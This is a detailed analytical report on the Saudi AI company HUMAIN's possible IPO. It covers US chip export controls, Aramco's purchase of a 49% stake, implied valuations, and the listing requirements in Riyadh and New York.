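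The local market is weak. Semafor reports that the war and slower government spending have led Saudi companies to abandon listing plans and seek foreign capital in other ways. The Al Ghowairi offering could have raised up to $800 million, which would have made it one of the region's largest IPOs of 2026. HUMAIN would probably want several times that amount, which helps explain Amin's interest in New York.

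Davis's argument gives HUMAIN a reason to list eventually, but no obvious reason to start hiring in September 2026. One possible reason is that the team will be useful long before the IPO. A bank considering a loan and a pension fund considering the data-centre fund will ask many of the same questions as a future shareholder. Bloomberg reported on that fund in the same week as Amin's post.

### Access to American chips

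Mohammed Soliman's explanation has less to do with money. He argues that outside investors help HUMAIN keep its access to American chips, and told Hancock that bringing them in prepares the company for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". G42 is HUMAIN's counterpart in the UAE.

G42's arrangement began when BIS, the US export-control agency, moved the UAE into country group A:5 on 10 July 2026. The group consists mostly of close US allies, to which exporters can send many sensitive goods without applying for individual licences. The UAE was the first Arab country to join, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). Squire Patton Boggs writes in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* that the designation "sits oddly", since A:5 members usually belong to international export-control regimes and the UAE does not.

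The reasons for the upgrade were largely military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its support in Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran), and its commitment to keep sensitive technology from being diverted. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States.

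Despite the UAE's A:5 status, buyers there still need a BIS licence for advanced AI chips unless the recipient and all the users are on an approved list, under the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The list covers UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies. It also names eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with G42 and its cloud business, Core42.

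The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply to BIS again. Under the rule, the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on such a request. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS did not say what becoming a US company involves. It could mean an American headquarters, an American majority owner, or both.

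On 15 July, five days after the rule took effect, the Emirati newspaper البيان's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. By early September, reports described a much bigger plan. According to Hancock, Bloomberg wrote that executives had held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. The Chinese news outlet 界面's *阿布扎比AI企业G42据悉考虑融资数十亿美元* (2026) described early talks to raise billions of dollars, though the amount and form were undecided. None of these reports describes an agreed sale.

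界面 lists two American firms, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, as already among G42's investors, alongside Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala. BIS nevertheless treats G42 as an Emirati company that has yet to become American, so a minority stake, even one held by Microsoft, was evidently not enough to make it American in BIS's view.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Country status | A:5 since July 2026 | No A:5 status |
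| Government agencies | No licence needed for advanced chips | Licence needed |
| State-backed AI company | G42: no licence needed until 6 April 2027 | HUMAIN: licence needed; up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents approved in November 2025 |
| Large American technology companies | No licence needed for eight named companies | Licence needed |

Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template if Washington considers similar treatment for other Gulf countries. But an upgrade for Saudi Arabia might do little for HUMAIN. If BIS used the same wording, the exemption for government agencies would not cover HUMAIN, because it is a state-owned company. It would need its own place on the list, perhaps with the same condition that G42 faces.

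Saudi Arabia's relations with China could make Washington more reluctant. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) reported in September that the kingdom was deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing large American partnerships. There were similar worries about HUMAIN's first licences in 2025.

### Whether public shareholders would count

Soliman spoke of outside investors in general and of "a possible American majority". An IPO would bring in thousands of outside investors, both funds and individuals, each with a small stake.

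*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in November 2026, gives some idea of how BIS decides whether a company is American. It introduces a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States, if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The exemption doesn't apply to Saudi Arabia, and BIS might use another test for G42. But if BIS used this test for HUMAIN, a Nasdaq listing would make no difference, because HUMAIN would still be headquartered in Riyadh and have a Saudi parent.

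A normal offering would also be too small to give Americans a majority. If HUMAIN issued new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged company, PIF and Aramco, both controlled by the Saudi state, would still hold 80%. To give Americans a majority by issuing new shares, HUMAIN would have to more than double its number of shares. Even then, if the American-held 51% were spread among thousands of separate investors, HUMAIN would have no American parent company.

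Public shareholders can also sell whenever they like, to almost anyone, so HUMAIN could not promise BIS that the Americans who bought its shares in 2029 would still own them in 2030. A strategic investor (a company that buys a large stake for business reasons) could sign a contract to keep its shares for years, appoint directors and put its own security staff in the data centres. An investor like Microsoft would also risk its own standing with BIS if chips went missing.

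A US listing would still help a little. HUMAIN would have to publish regular reports and would face penalties under American law for false statements in them, so officials would have more information than they have now. American pension funds that owned the shares would also want HUMAIN to keep getting chips, and might tell Congress so.

But HUMAIN needs chips for data centres due to open in 2027, and it is unlikely to list before late 2028. Soliman's explanation fits the sale of a large stake to an American company much better than it fits an IPO. PIF would find such a sale hard to accept if the buyer wanted a majority, because it created HUMAIN to carry out Saudi Arabia's own AI ambitions.

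### After the post

Saudi Arabia's export status appears unchanged since September, with no public report of an upgrade. The rule in force since 19 November 2026 restores licence requirements for advanced chips going to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Saudi Arabia is in D:4, which the UAE left in July.

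HUMAIN now knows that the administration no longer plans to replace the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress this in July 2026, according to Morgan Lewis, and BIS formally abolished most of the rule in November.

BIS also now requires a supplier to get a licence before shipping advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, or fewer of the newer chips HUMAIN has been installing. A data centre that was already above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to keep serving those customers. HUMAIN hasn't announced any Chinese customers for its computing, but it will have to check who ultimately owns each customer, and anyone buying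 its shares would want to know how well it does so.

HUMAIN has not publicly named anyone who joined the IPO team, and no bank appointments or revised date for the offering have been reported. Aramco completed its purchase of a 49% stake in HUMAIN on 1 November. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026) quotes a joint statement from PIF and Aramco about faster growth and the AI assets and staff that both would contribute.

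Three months of silence is not a bad sign, because companies rarely announce that they have hired a few strategists, and banks can work on an offering for months before it becomes public. If HUMAIN still had no banks by the end of 2027, a listing in October 2028 would start to look unlikely, though one in October 2029 would still be possible.

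## November 2026: Aramco buys 49%

Aramco acquired 49% of HUMAIN on 1 November 2026 through a wholly owned subsidiary, and PIF kept the other 51%. The $2.6 billion in the headline of Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) covers only Aramco's cash contribution, 9.9 billion riyals during 2026. Aramco is also contributing AI, computing and digital assets, whose value the two owners did not announce. According to the joint statement, which Abdel Azim reproduces, the cash goes from Aramco to HUMAIN. PIF therefore gave up almost half of the company without announcing any payment to itself.

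### A year of negotiation

PIF and Aramco announced the plan on 28 October 2025, after signing a non-binding term sheet, which outlines the main points of a deal before the contracts are written. PIF and Aramco (2025) described Aramco's future stake only as a "significant minority". Both would put AI assets and staff into HUMAIN. PIF had already transferred the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI) to it earlier that year. Wamda (2025) reported that the purchase still needed definitive agreements and regulatory approval.

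In March 2026 Aramco said its plans were "progressing", according to Leaders MENA. It eventually bought 49%, nearly the largest stake that would leave PIF a majority.

The joint statement does not include the date when the two sides fixed the price. HUMAIN changed a great deal after October 2025, when it had no American permission to buy Nvidia's best chips and no stake in xAI. If the two sides fixed the price then, Aramco probably paid less than its stake was worth by November 2026.

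### The assets Aramco is contributing

The best clue to the assets is a report from the time of the term sheet. Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* listed Aramco Digital, the subsidiary Amin used to run, and the Groq data centre, with its 19,000 language processing units, among Aramco's AI assets. Both are likely candidates, but the closing statement does not name them, and the list could have changed in a year.

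Aramco may also be contributing shares in other companies. In the English statement, Yazeed Al-Humied, a deputy governor of PIF, spoke of bringing the two owners' "AI portfolio of investments together under HUMAIN". Al-Eqtisadiah's *أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026) quotes the Arabic version, in which he spoke only of AI "assets".

The difference matters because Aramco's venture funds own stakes in AI companies. One fund, Prosperity7, joined a roughly $400 million round for the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI in 2024 and helped lead a $305 million round for Together AI in February 2025, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. The Together AI stake would suit HUMAIN, which already works with the company. A stake in Zhipu would be awkward because HUMAIN depends on persuading Washington that its chips won't help China.

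Press reports of Aramco's results, published two days after the closing, did not settle the value of the transferred assets. Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026) mentions a "transfer of assets" but gives no figure. Aramco's spending gives a rough idea. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, Aramco launched Aramco Digital in early 2023 with a plan to invest $1.9 billion over three years. Middle East AI News attributes the $1.5 billion for expanding the Groq site to Aramco. The two sums may overlap, and neither is a valuation, since a software business can be worth far more or far less than it cost and chips lose value quickly.

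Aramco's audited accounts for 2026, due in early 2027, may have a figure. Under international accounting standards, a company with a stake this large normally records its share of the other company's profit or loss. But Aramco must give separate details only for material investments. Its net profit was $36.3 billion in the third quarter alone (Al-Kinani, 2026, *Aramco’s Q3 profit jumps 34.5% to $36.3bn*), so its auditors might well let it combine HUMAIN with other holdings.

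### What the price implies

If Aramco received its 49% in return for its contribution, the value of the whole company, including that contribution, is the contribution divided by 0.49. Counting only the $2.6 billion in cash, that is about $5.3 billion. Each extra $1 billion of assets, or of cash promised for later years, adds about $2 billion to the company's value.

| Assumed value of Aramco's assets | Implied value of HUMAIN | PIF's 51% | Raised by new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged company, at that value |
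|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5.3 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.3 billion |
| $1.5 billion | $8.4 billion | $4.3 billion | $2.1 billion |
| $3 billion | $11.4 billion | $5.8 billion | $2.9 billion |
| $5 billion | $15.5 billion | $7.9 billion | $3.9 billion |

The lowest value, $5.3 billion, is hard to believe. HUMAIN's xAI shares, at their cost of $3 billion, and Aramco's cash add up to $5.6 billion. At the lowest value, HUMAIN's data centres, chips, software and customer contracts would together be worth less than its debts.

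HUMAIN could have large undisclosed debts, or it could have paid for the xAI shares partly with Aramco's money, in which case adding the two counts some of that money twice. More likely, Aramco's assets account for much of the price, or the owners agreed on a low valuation before HUMAIN bought into xAI.

### One state on both sides

A sale price is usually good evidence of value because the seller wants more and the buyer wants to pay less. It is weaker evidence here because the state owns PIF outright and controls Aramco, which Business Standard's *Saudi Aramco Q3 net profit rises 35% on higher oil prices* (2026) describes as "majority state-owned". Yasir Al-Rumayyan became Aramco's chairman in 2019 while also running PIF. PIF and Aramco did not announce an auction or a rival bidder.

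If Aramco put in $1 billion more than its stake was worth, it would still own 49% of the excess through HUMAIN, so it would lose $510 million and PIF would gain the same amount. Most of this would cancel out for the state. Aramco's private shareholders would bear a loss, but they own too little of the company to stop the deal.

PIF and Aramco also had reasons for agreeing to the deal that an ordinary investor wouldn't have. PIF wants its companies to depend on it less, and Aramco expects to use HUMAIN's computers. An investor who gets neither benefit might value the same shares at less. The investor might value the shares at more if the state set a low price to help Aramco or used a year-old figure.

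Payment terms can make a price misleading too. In 2024 the chemicals company SABIC, which Aramco controls, sold the steelmaker Hadeed to PIF. SABIC received 3.2 billion riyals ($850 million) of the price only in the first half of 2025 and was still owed another 1.9 billion riyals, according to Aramco's *Second quarter and half year interim report 2025*. A seller that waits a year or more for its money has accepted less than the headline price. If Aramco has promised HUMAIN further cash after 2026, the delay would lower the implied value in the same way.

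A sale at a published price to a large investor with no ties to the Saudi state would better indicate what the public would pay.

### Who could sell, and who would lose control

HUMAIN now has two shareholders that could sell in an IPO. Neither has announced that it intends to, and they haven't published any agreement on board seats, vetoes or share sales. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that both will oversee HUMAIN's growth plans, so Aramco probably has more influence than a passive investor. If major decisions need Aramco's consent, PIF doesn't fully control HUMAIN even with 51%.

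Suppose HUMAIN has 100 million shares, of which PIF owns 51 million and Aramco 49 million, and it issues 25 million new shares to the public. The new shares would be 20% of the new total of 125 million. PIF's 51 million shares would then be 40.8% of the company, and Aramco's 49 million would be 39.2%.

The table compares this with two other ways of putting 20% in public hands.

| | Before | 25 million new shares | Aramco sells 20 million shares | 2 million new shares, and Aramco sells 18.4 million |
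|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIF | 51% | 40.8% | 51% | 50% |
| Aramco | 49% | 39.2% | 29% | 30% |
| Public | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| HUMAIN's part of the proceeds | – | All | None | About a tenth |

If HUMAIN issued 2 million new shares, PIF would own exactly half of the company, so HUMAIN must issue fewer than that for PIF to keep its majority. HUMAIN could therefore raise very little from an IPO. At the values implied by Aramco's purchase, 2 million new shares would bring in between $106 million and $310 million, while HUMAIN's building programme will cost at least $100 billion.

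PIF could keep its 51% stake by buying new shares itself. If the public got 20% and Aramco neither bought nor sold, PIF would have to buy about 35 million new shares and the public about 34 million. PIF would spend more than all the outside investors combined, which would defeat the purpose of seeking outside money.

The limit also applies before an IPO. PIF would lose its majority if a chip supplier or an American strategic investor bought new shares amounting to more than 2% of the enlarged company.

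PIF might accept this. The state would still control 80% of the votes after a 20% offering, provided PIF and Aramco voted together and every share carried one vote. PIF might even see an advantage, because a company has to include the debts of businesses it controls in its group accounts. With 40.8% against Aramco's 39.2%, PIF could probably argue that it no longer controlled HUMAIN and keep HUMAIN's future borrowing, tens of billions of dollars, out of those accounts. HUMAIN's lenders would be less pleased if they had been counting on PIF to support the company.

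New shareholders would want to know which owner was in charge. With 20% of the votes, public shareholders could decide any dispute between PIF and Aramco, but could not outvote the two together.

### Aramco as owner and customer

Aramco could become one of HUMAIN's largest customers. By late 2025 it had identified 442 uses for AI and deployed more than 200 AI systems, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. At the Fadhili gas plant, Aramco tested a system that learns by trial and error how to run gas treatment. Between October 2024 and April 2025 the system cut the use of purification chemicals and steam by 10% to 15% and energy use by about 5%, and Aramco then kept it permanently.

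Aramco estimated that its AI systems generated 9.8 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) of value in 2025, up 45% in a year and almost exactly the amount of cash it is putting into HUMAIN. That figure combines lower running costs, extra revenue and investments Aramco no longer had to make, so it isn't profit. A company that believes it gains that much a year from AI has good reason to buy more computing, but the joint statement doesn't commit Aramco to buying any specific amount.

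Aramco's interests as a customer differ from those of HUMAIN's other shareholders. If Aramco held 39.2% after an IPO and HUMAIN cut its annual bill by $100 million, Aramco would lose $39.2 million as its share of HUMAIN's lower profit, leaving it $60.8 million better off before tax. PIF would lose $40.8 million and public shareholders $20 million.

Aramco could profit from overpaying HUMAIN before an IPO. If it paid an extra $100 million a year and investors valued HUMAIN at 20 times its annual profit, HUMAIN would appear to be worth $2 billion more, and Aramco's 49% stake $980 million more. There is no evidence that Aramco has done this, but investors would have to rule it out by comparing the prices Aramco pays with those HUMAIN charges unrelated customers.

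Disclosure rules would only partly help buyers of the shares. The international standard on related parties, IAS 24, generally requires a company to report what it sells to a major shareholder and what that shareholder owes it. But HUMAIN could probably use the standard's exemption for companies controlled by the same government. It would still have to describe each significant deal with Aramco and give the amount, but for smaller deals that are significant only in total, it could give just a general indication of their extent. The same exemption would cover HUMAIN's sales to ministries and to PIF's other companies. If the prospectus relied on it fully, buyers would not know how much of the revenue came from the state.

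HUMAIN could disclose more than the minimum. The most useful additions for investors would be separate revenue figures for Aramco, other state bodies and all other customers, and a statement of whether directors with ties to Aramco vote on contracts with Aramco.

Aramco now owns 49% of HUMAIN and has also invested in Together AI. It therefore has a financial interest in both companies in the partnership behind HUMAIN's largest revenue forecast.

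### Whether a listing is now less urgent

At Bernstein's October prices, Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash would cover only about four months of the construction HUMAIN needs to meet its 2030 target, even if lenders paid 70% of the cost of each data centre and the owners 30%.

Aramco could put more money into HUMAIN. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was $28.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua. Al-Kinani reports a base dividend of $21.9 billion, which left $6.3 billion. It was a good quarter, and Business Standard attributes part of the higher earnings to oil prices. The same calculation for a year earlier leaves only about $2.4 billion, less than the cash now promised to HUMAIN.

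On the lowest full-cost estimate, $104 billion for 3 gigawatts, the owners' 30% is about $31 billion, or nearly $8 billion a year if they spread it over four years. Aramco's 49% of that would be just under $4 billion a year, which it could afford while oil prices are high. PIF would owe slightly more, and PIF is the owner that wants to spend less. Aramco can't cover PIF's contribution by buying new shares, because PIF would quickly lose its majority. Aramco could lend HUMAIN the money instead, but HUMAIN would have to repay it.

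Aramco has therefore made it easier for HUMAIN to get through 2027 without selling shares to the public, but has done little to reduce its need for outside money after that. A listing in late 2028 or 2029 is still plausible. A second owner could delay it if Aramco and PIF disagree about which of them should give up shares.

Analysts have said little in public about the IPO timetable since the deal closed. Al-Eqtisadiah argues that Aramco's industrial experience may help HUMAIN with one of the industry's hardest problems, moving from building data centres and models to selling services that make money. Success at this would help a listing more than the $2.6 billion, but Aramco has mostly used AI to save money in its own business, which is easier than selling it to outside customers. The owners' joint statement does not mention an IPO. Al-Humied came closest, saying the deal would support PIF's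 aim of "further expanding private sector participation across our portfolio".

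## What Riyadh and New York would require before a listing by 2029

HUMAIN can't meet the written conditions of Riyadh's main market before May 2028, because an applicant must have been in business for three years. The Capital Market Authority (CMA) also requires accounts for three financial years, and if it refuses to count the partial year 2025 as one of them, HUMAIN would have to wait until about April 2029. New York sets no minimum age for a company, but would require HUMAIN to publish much more about its customers, chips and owners.

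### Conditions for the main market in Riyadh

The CMA sets most of the conditions in its *Rules on the Offer of Securities and Continuing Obligations* (2017), last amended in January 2026. The Saudi Exchange's *Become an Issuer* and Baker McKenzie's *Principal listing and maintenance requirements and procedures* (2026) describe the rest.

| Condition | Requirement | HUMAIN's position |
|---|---|---|
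| Audited accounts | Three financial years | 2026 is its first full year |
| Same main activity | Three years before applying | Met in May 2028, counting from the launch |
| Market value | At least 300 million riyals ($80 million) | Far above |
| Free float | At least 30%, unless the CMA allows less | No plan announced |
| Public shareholders | At least 200 | Easy to meet |
| Working capital | Enough for 12 months after the prospectus | Depends on its loans and owners |
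| Lock-up on founders | No sales for six months after trading starts; up to five years in some cases | Would apply to PIF |

A 30% float is large enough that HUMAIN would have good reason to ask the CMA for a smaller one. If HUMAIN issued new shares equal to 30% of the enlarged company, PIF's stake would fall from 51% to 35.7% and Aramco's from 49% to 34.3%. At the values implied by Aramco's purchase, the new shares would raise between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. All 39 IPOs in the Middle East and North Africa in the first nine months of 2025 together raised $5.6 billion, according to EY (2025).

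A company that has restructured must also wait one financial year before applying. The CMA's definition of restructuring includes buying assets worth at least 30% of the company's own net assets, and the assets Aramco is contributing may be large enough to count. That would do little harm, since the wait would end at the start of 2028, before HUMAIN has enough accounts to apply. A similar deal in mid-2028 would be much worse. If "one financial year" means a complete calendar year, HUMAIN couldn't apply until January 2030.

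The rule presumably excludes ordinary spending on chips and buildings, since otherwise no fast-growing builder could list. But the CMA might apply it to another investment the size of HUMAIN's $3 billion xAI stake. Baker McKenzie adds that the CMA applies the same wait after a company changes its capital using outside money. The amended offer rules contain no such condition, so it may come from other rules or from CMA practice. HUMAIN should find out whether the wait applies before it sells shares to an American investor, because a sale in 2028 could rule out a listing in 2029.

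In February 2026 the CMA published a draft that would let subsidiaries of main-market companies list without an IPO (*The CMA Calls for Public Consultation on the Mechanism for Listing Subsidiaries*, 2026). HUMAIN probably wouldn't qualify, because PIF, which controls it, is not listed, and Aramco, which is on the main market, owns only 49%. A listing without an IPO would also raise no money for data centres.

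### Does HUMAIN have to be profitable?

Semafor reported that young companies generally need a record of profits to list in Riyadh, unless the regulator grants a waiver. The written rules have no profit test. Their closest requirement is 12 months of working capital, which a loss-making company can meet with borrowed money or cash from its owners.

Semafor must therefore be describing the regulator's practice. The CMA has wide discretion, since its board can reject a company that meets every condition if it considers the company unsuitable or the listing bad for investors. The Saudi Exchange also advertises that Nomu, its smaller market for companies that can't meet the main market's conditions, requires "no profitability track record", which suggests that profits matter for a main market listing.

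HUMAIN could ask for leniency by arguing that its losses are the normal cost of building data centres. This would not require a formal exemption. It could also use a written clause that lets the CMA waive any of the conditions for a public offer, including three years of accounts, if the offering serves investors and they have enough information to judge it.

Semafor names no company that has received a waiver, but the state has let a start-up list before. The Saudi arm of the mobile operator Zain began trading in Riyadh in March 2008, five months before it opened its network. The rules have changed since, but the reasoning could apply to HUMAIN. The government wanted a new national network and was willing to let the public help pay for it before it earned anything. Leniency may come with a longer lock-up. Baker McKenzie cites telecoms companies as the example of businesses whose founders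 had to keep their shares for up to five years. If the CMA treated HUMAIN the same way, PIF could not raise cash from its remaining shares until the 2030s.

Losses could also cause trouble after the listing. *Saudi regulator proposes giving shareholders more say over loss-making firms and boards* (Hadchity, 2026) covers a CMA proposal from October. At HUMAIN, the proposal would mostly give PIF and Aramco more say, unless the final rules excluded controlling owners from the vote.

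### Forecasts in the prospectus

At the start of November 2026 the CMA approved tighter IPO rules, which took effect on publication. A company must now publish financial projections, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Tightens IPO Rules, Requires Underwriters to Purchase All Offered Shares* (2026). According to Al-Eqtisadiah, the rules partly tighten existing requirements and add provisions on how investors prove they have the cash for their orders, when orders become binding, and when the underwriter commits.

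The projections matter most for HUMAIN. It has publicized a target of 3 gigawatts by 2030 and a partnership that should bring in $5 billion a year, without giving the assumptions behind either figure. HUMAIN would have to explain in a prospectus how much of that revenue it keeps, and it would risk legal claims if the numbers turned out to be misleading.

A dual listing would make it harder for HUMAIN to publish a forecast. US law protects companies from many lawsuits over honest but wrong predictions, but the protection doesn't cover IPOs, so American prospectuses rarely contain forecasts. If HUMAIN gave buyers in Riyadh a forecast, it would probably have to give buyers in New York the same one, and American shareholders could sue over it without HUMAIN having that protection.

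The CMA already required banks to underwrite an IPO in full, and the new rules strengthen that duty. In October, when the rules were still a proposal, *Saudi market reforms could stall IPO recovery* (Martin, 2026) argued that they could lower valuations and deter banks from backing deals. Banks underwriting a $6.6 billion sale of HUMAIN shares would have to buy whatever investors didn't, up to the full amount, so they would want a low price or a smaller offering.

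### Conditions in New York

An American listing would most likely use depositary receipts, which are certificates that a bank issues abroad against shares it holds in Saudi Arabia. They trade in dollars, and the bank passes on dividends. The CMA's *Instructions on Issuing Depositary Receipts Out of the Kingdom* (2026) require the CMA's prior approval and simultaneous disclosure in both countries. The instructions cover shares already listed in Saudi Arabia, so HUMAIN couldn't use depositary receipts to list in New York first. It could instead list a holding company registered abroad, but the Saudi state is unlikely to want its AI company to become legally foreign.

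HUMAIN would register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form F-1, the version of the American prospectus for foreign companies. The SEC usually sends its first comments about four weeks after a filing, and several rounds can follow.

HUMAIN would qualify for this treatment as a "foreign private issuer". At the start of 2026, a foreign company lost that status only if Americans held more than half of its votes and it had most of its management, assets or administration in the United States. PIF's and Aramco's shareholdings would keep the American share of HUMAIN's votes well below half.

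Foreign private issuers can report under international accounting standards without reconciling their figures to American standards, but only if they follow the international standards exactly as the International Accounting Standards Board issues them. Saudi companies use a locally endorsed version, so HUMAIN's auditor would have to confirm that the accounts satisfy both. The auditor must also be registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, and follow its standards for every year in the prospectus. The prospectus normally covers three years, though a company with annual revenue below $1.235 billion can usually show two.

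If HUMAIN's 2026 accounts are to appear in an American prospectus, the company should have them audited to American standards now. Otherwise its auditors would have to redo work on years-old transactions in 2028 or 2029.

The New York exchanges' own thresholds are low for a company of this size. Nasdaq's top tier accepts a company with a market value of $160 million, total assets of $80 million and shareholders' equity of $55 million, even if it has no profit or revenue. The public must hold shares worth at least $45 million, but Nasdaq sets no minimum percentage, whereas Riyadh requires 30%. CoreWeave listed on Nasdaq after a loss-making year. The New York Stock Exchange also has a route based on market value alone.

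A foreign company listed in New York must file an annual report within four months of the end of its financial year and publish half-year results. It must also file in the United States any important information it publishes at home. Saudi deadlines are stricter, with quarterly results due within 30 days and annual accounts within three months, so a New York listing would add few deadlines. It would also make lawsuits more likely, because American shareholders can sue together as a class and their lawyers often work for a share of the winnings.

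In March 2025 the SEC let more companies submit draft registration statements confidentially, which would help HUMAIN avoid an embarrassing public withdrawal. In June 2025 it asked whether to narrow the definition of a foreign private issuer, because many such companies' shares trade almost entirely in the United States and the companies face little supervision at home. One option was to require real trading on a foreign exchange. HUMAIN would be more likely to pass that test if its shares also traded in Riyadh than if it listed only in New York.

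In December 2025, Congress passed a law that requires directors and senior officers of foreign private issuers to report their holdings and trades in the company's shares. It took effect in March 2026. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs HUMAIN, so he would have to file these reports with the SEC if he were still on the board at the listing and no exemption applied.

### What HUMAIN would find hardest to disclose

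The Crown Prince's role as chairman raises a larger problem than share reports. Every director of a company selling shares in the United States can be held liable for false statements in the registration document. In 2022 an American court dismissed a lawsuit against the Crown Prince because he had immunity as a head of government. Investors would want to be able to hold the board to account, and the Saudi government would not want its prime minister named in a shareholder lawsuit. The simplest solution is for someone else to chair HUMAIN before it files. This would also help in Riyadh, where each director must sign a declaration to the CMA.

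HUMAIN would also have to describe its dealings with its owners more fully than Saudi accounting rules alone require. The SEC's disclosure form separately requires three years of material or unusual transactions with companies under common control, even where the accounting exemption for companies under the same government applies. These would include Aramco's computing contracts, loans from Infra and sales to PIF's other companies. Some of these dealings are probably on ordinary terms, which HUMAIN would have its first chance to show in a prospectus.

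Disclosing customers would be almost as difficult. International accounting standards require a company to report how much revenue comes from any customer that accounts for 10% or more of the total. The company can leave out the customer's name, but an American prospectus normally identifies a customer on which the business depends, as CoreWeave's did with Microsoft. A company listing in New York must also file its most important contracts, though it can black out sensitive details such as prices. HUMAIN would have to separate firm contracts from framework agreements and deals it is only exploring, and explain how much of its revenue comes from companies in which it or Aramco has invested. Investors would find out if Luma AI or Together AI had signed for less than the announcements suggested.

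Chip licences are the one subject HUMAIN may not be free to discuss, because the conditions on its 2025 allowance are secret. A prospectus must disclose any important risk to the business, so HUMAIN would have to explain what could make Washington stop deliveries, and it might need the US government's agreement to describe the terms. Investors need to know how many chips HUMAIN can import and until when, not just that "export rules may change", which is true for every company that buys Nvidia's chips.

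### Counting back from 2029

Whether HUMAIN can use the beginning of Amin's window, October 2028 to October 2029, depends on how the CMA treats 2025.

HUMAIN launched on 12 May 2025, so its first period to 31 December lasted about seven and a half months. Saudi company law generally allows a first financial year of between six and 18 months, so HUMAIN could argue that 2025 was a complete financial year in law and that its accounts for 2025 to 2027 meet the requirement. The rules refer only to "three financial years", so the CMA might accept that argument or insist on three full years of trading.

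The table allows up to three months after the year-end for the audit, three to five months for the CMA to review the application, and another one to two months for the sale.

| Step | If 2025 counts | If 2025 doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2025–2027 | 2026–2028 |
| Accounts ready | End of March 2028 | End of March 2029 |
| Three years in business | Mid-May 2028 | Already met |
| Earliest application | Mid-May 2028 | Early April 2029 |
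| CMA approval | August to October 2028 | July to September 2029 |
| First day of trading | September to December 2028 | August to November 2029 |

If 2025 counts, HUMAIN can list around the start of Amin's window, with a year to spare. If it doesn't, a slow review would push the listing past the end of the window, though still within 2029. HUMAIN would also be asking investors to rely on accounts only a few months old, and it would have no time to wait out a weak market. CMA approvals generally last six months, so one delay could force it to repeat part of the process in 2030.

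HUMAIN could also try to count the history of the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, an older company that PIF transferred to it in 2025. The CMA lets an applicant count the years in which a subsidiary carried on the same main activity. But HUMAIN's biggest business is data centres, so it would be hard to claim that the older company had been doing the same thing. HUMAIN would still need the accounts.

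An autumn listing would also require recent accounts. The latest accounts can't be more than six months old when the CMA approves the application, so the December 2028 accounts would be enough only until the end of June 2029. After that, HUMAIN would need interim accounts reviewed by an auditor. The SEC has its own limits on the age of accounts, and both regulators would have to finish their reviews at about the same time for HUMAIN to sell shares in both countries at one price.

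Successful companies typically start preparing 12 to 24 months before an IPO, according to EY. Amin started hiring exactly 24 months before the earliest date in the table. On the later timetable, HUMAIN could wait until about mid-2028 to choose its banks.

### Aramco in 2019 and Americana in 2022

Aramco's IPO is the obvious precedent, because the same state considered selling shares abroad and decided against it. Mohammed bin Salman first spoke publicly of an Aramco listing in January 2016. The government hoped to complete it in 2018 and considered New York, London and Hong Kong. Khalid al-Falih, then energy minister and Aramco's chairman, said in 2018 that the company was too important to expose to the risk of American lawsuits. One concern was a 2016 US law that made it easier for families of 11 September victims to sue Saudi Arabia.

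Aramco listed only in Riyadh, in December 2019. It sold 1.5% of its shares for $25.6 billion, and later sales under the same offering took the total to $29.4 billion. The CMA was therefore willing to accept a float far below 30%. The listing took nearly four years even though Aramco was profitable and had decades of history, which shows how far a state-led listing can slip.

The comparison with Aramco is limited because Aramco earned more than almost any other company and didn't need the proceeds, which went to the state. HUMAIN needs money to build data centres. At the highest value implied by Aramco's purchase, 1.5% of HUMAIN would be worth about $230 million, so a float that small would solve the problem of control but raise little for construction.

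The legal risk is also different. HUMAIN has no oil reserves to disclose, and it does much of its business with American companies. PIF has been the majority owner of the electric-car maker Lucid, which is listed on Nasdaq, so another American listing is conceivable. But PIF has reason to be wary, because in 2023 a federal court in California rejected the fund and its governor's claim of immunity and ordered them to hand over documents and testify in a dispute over the LIV Golf tour. If HUMAIN listed in New York, lawyers in a shareholder case would probably ask for PIF's files.

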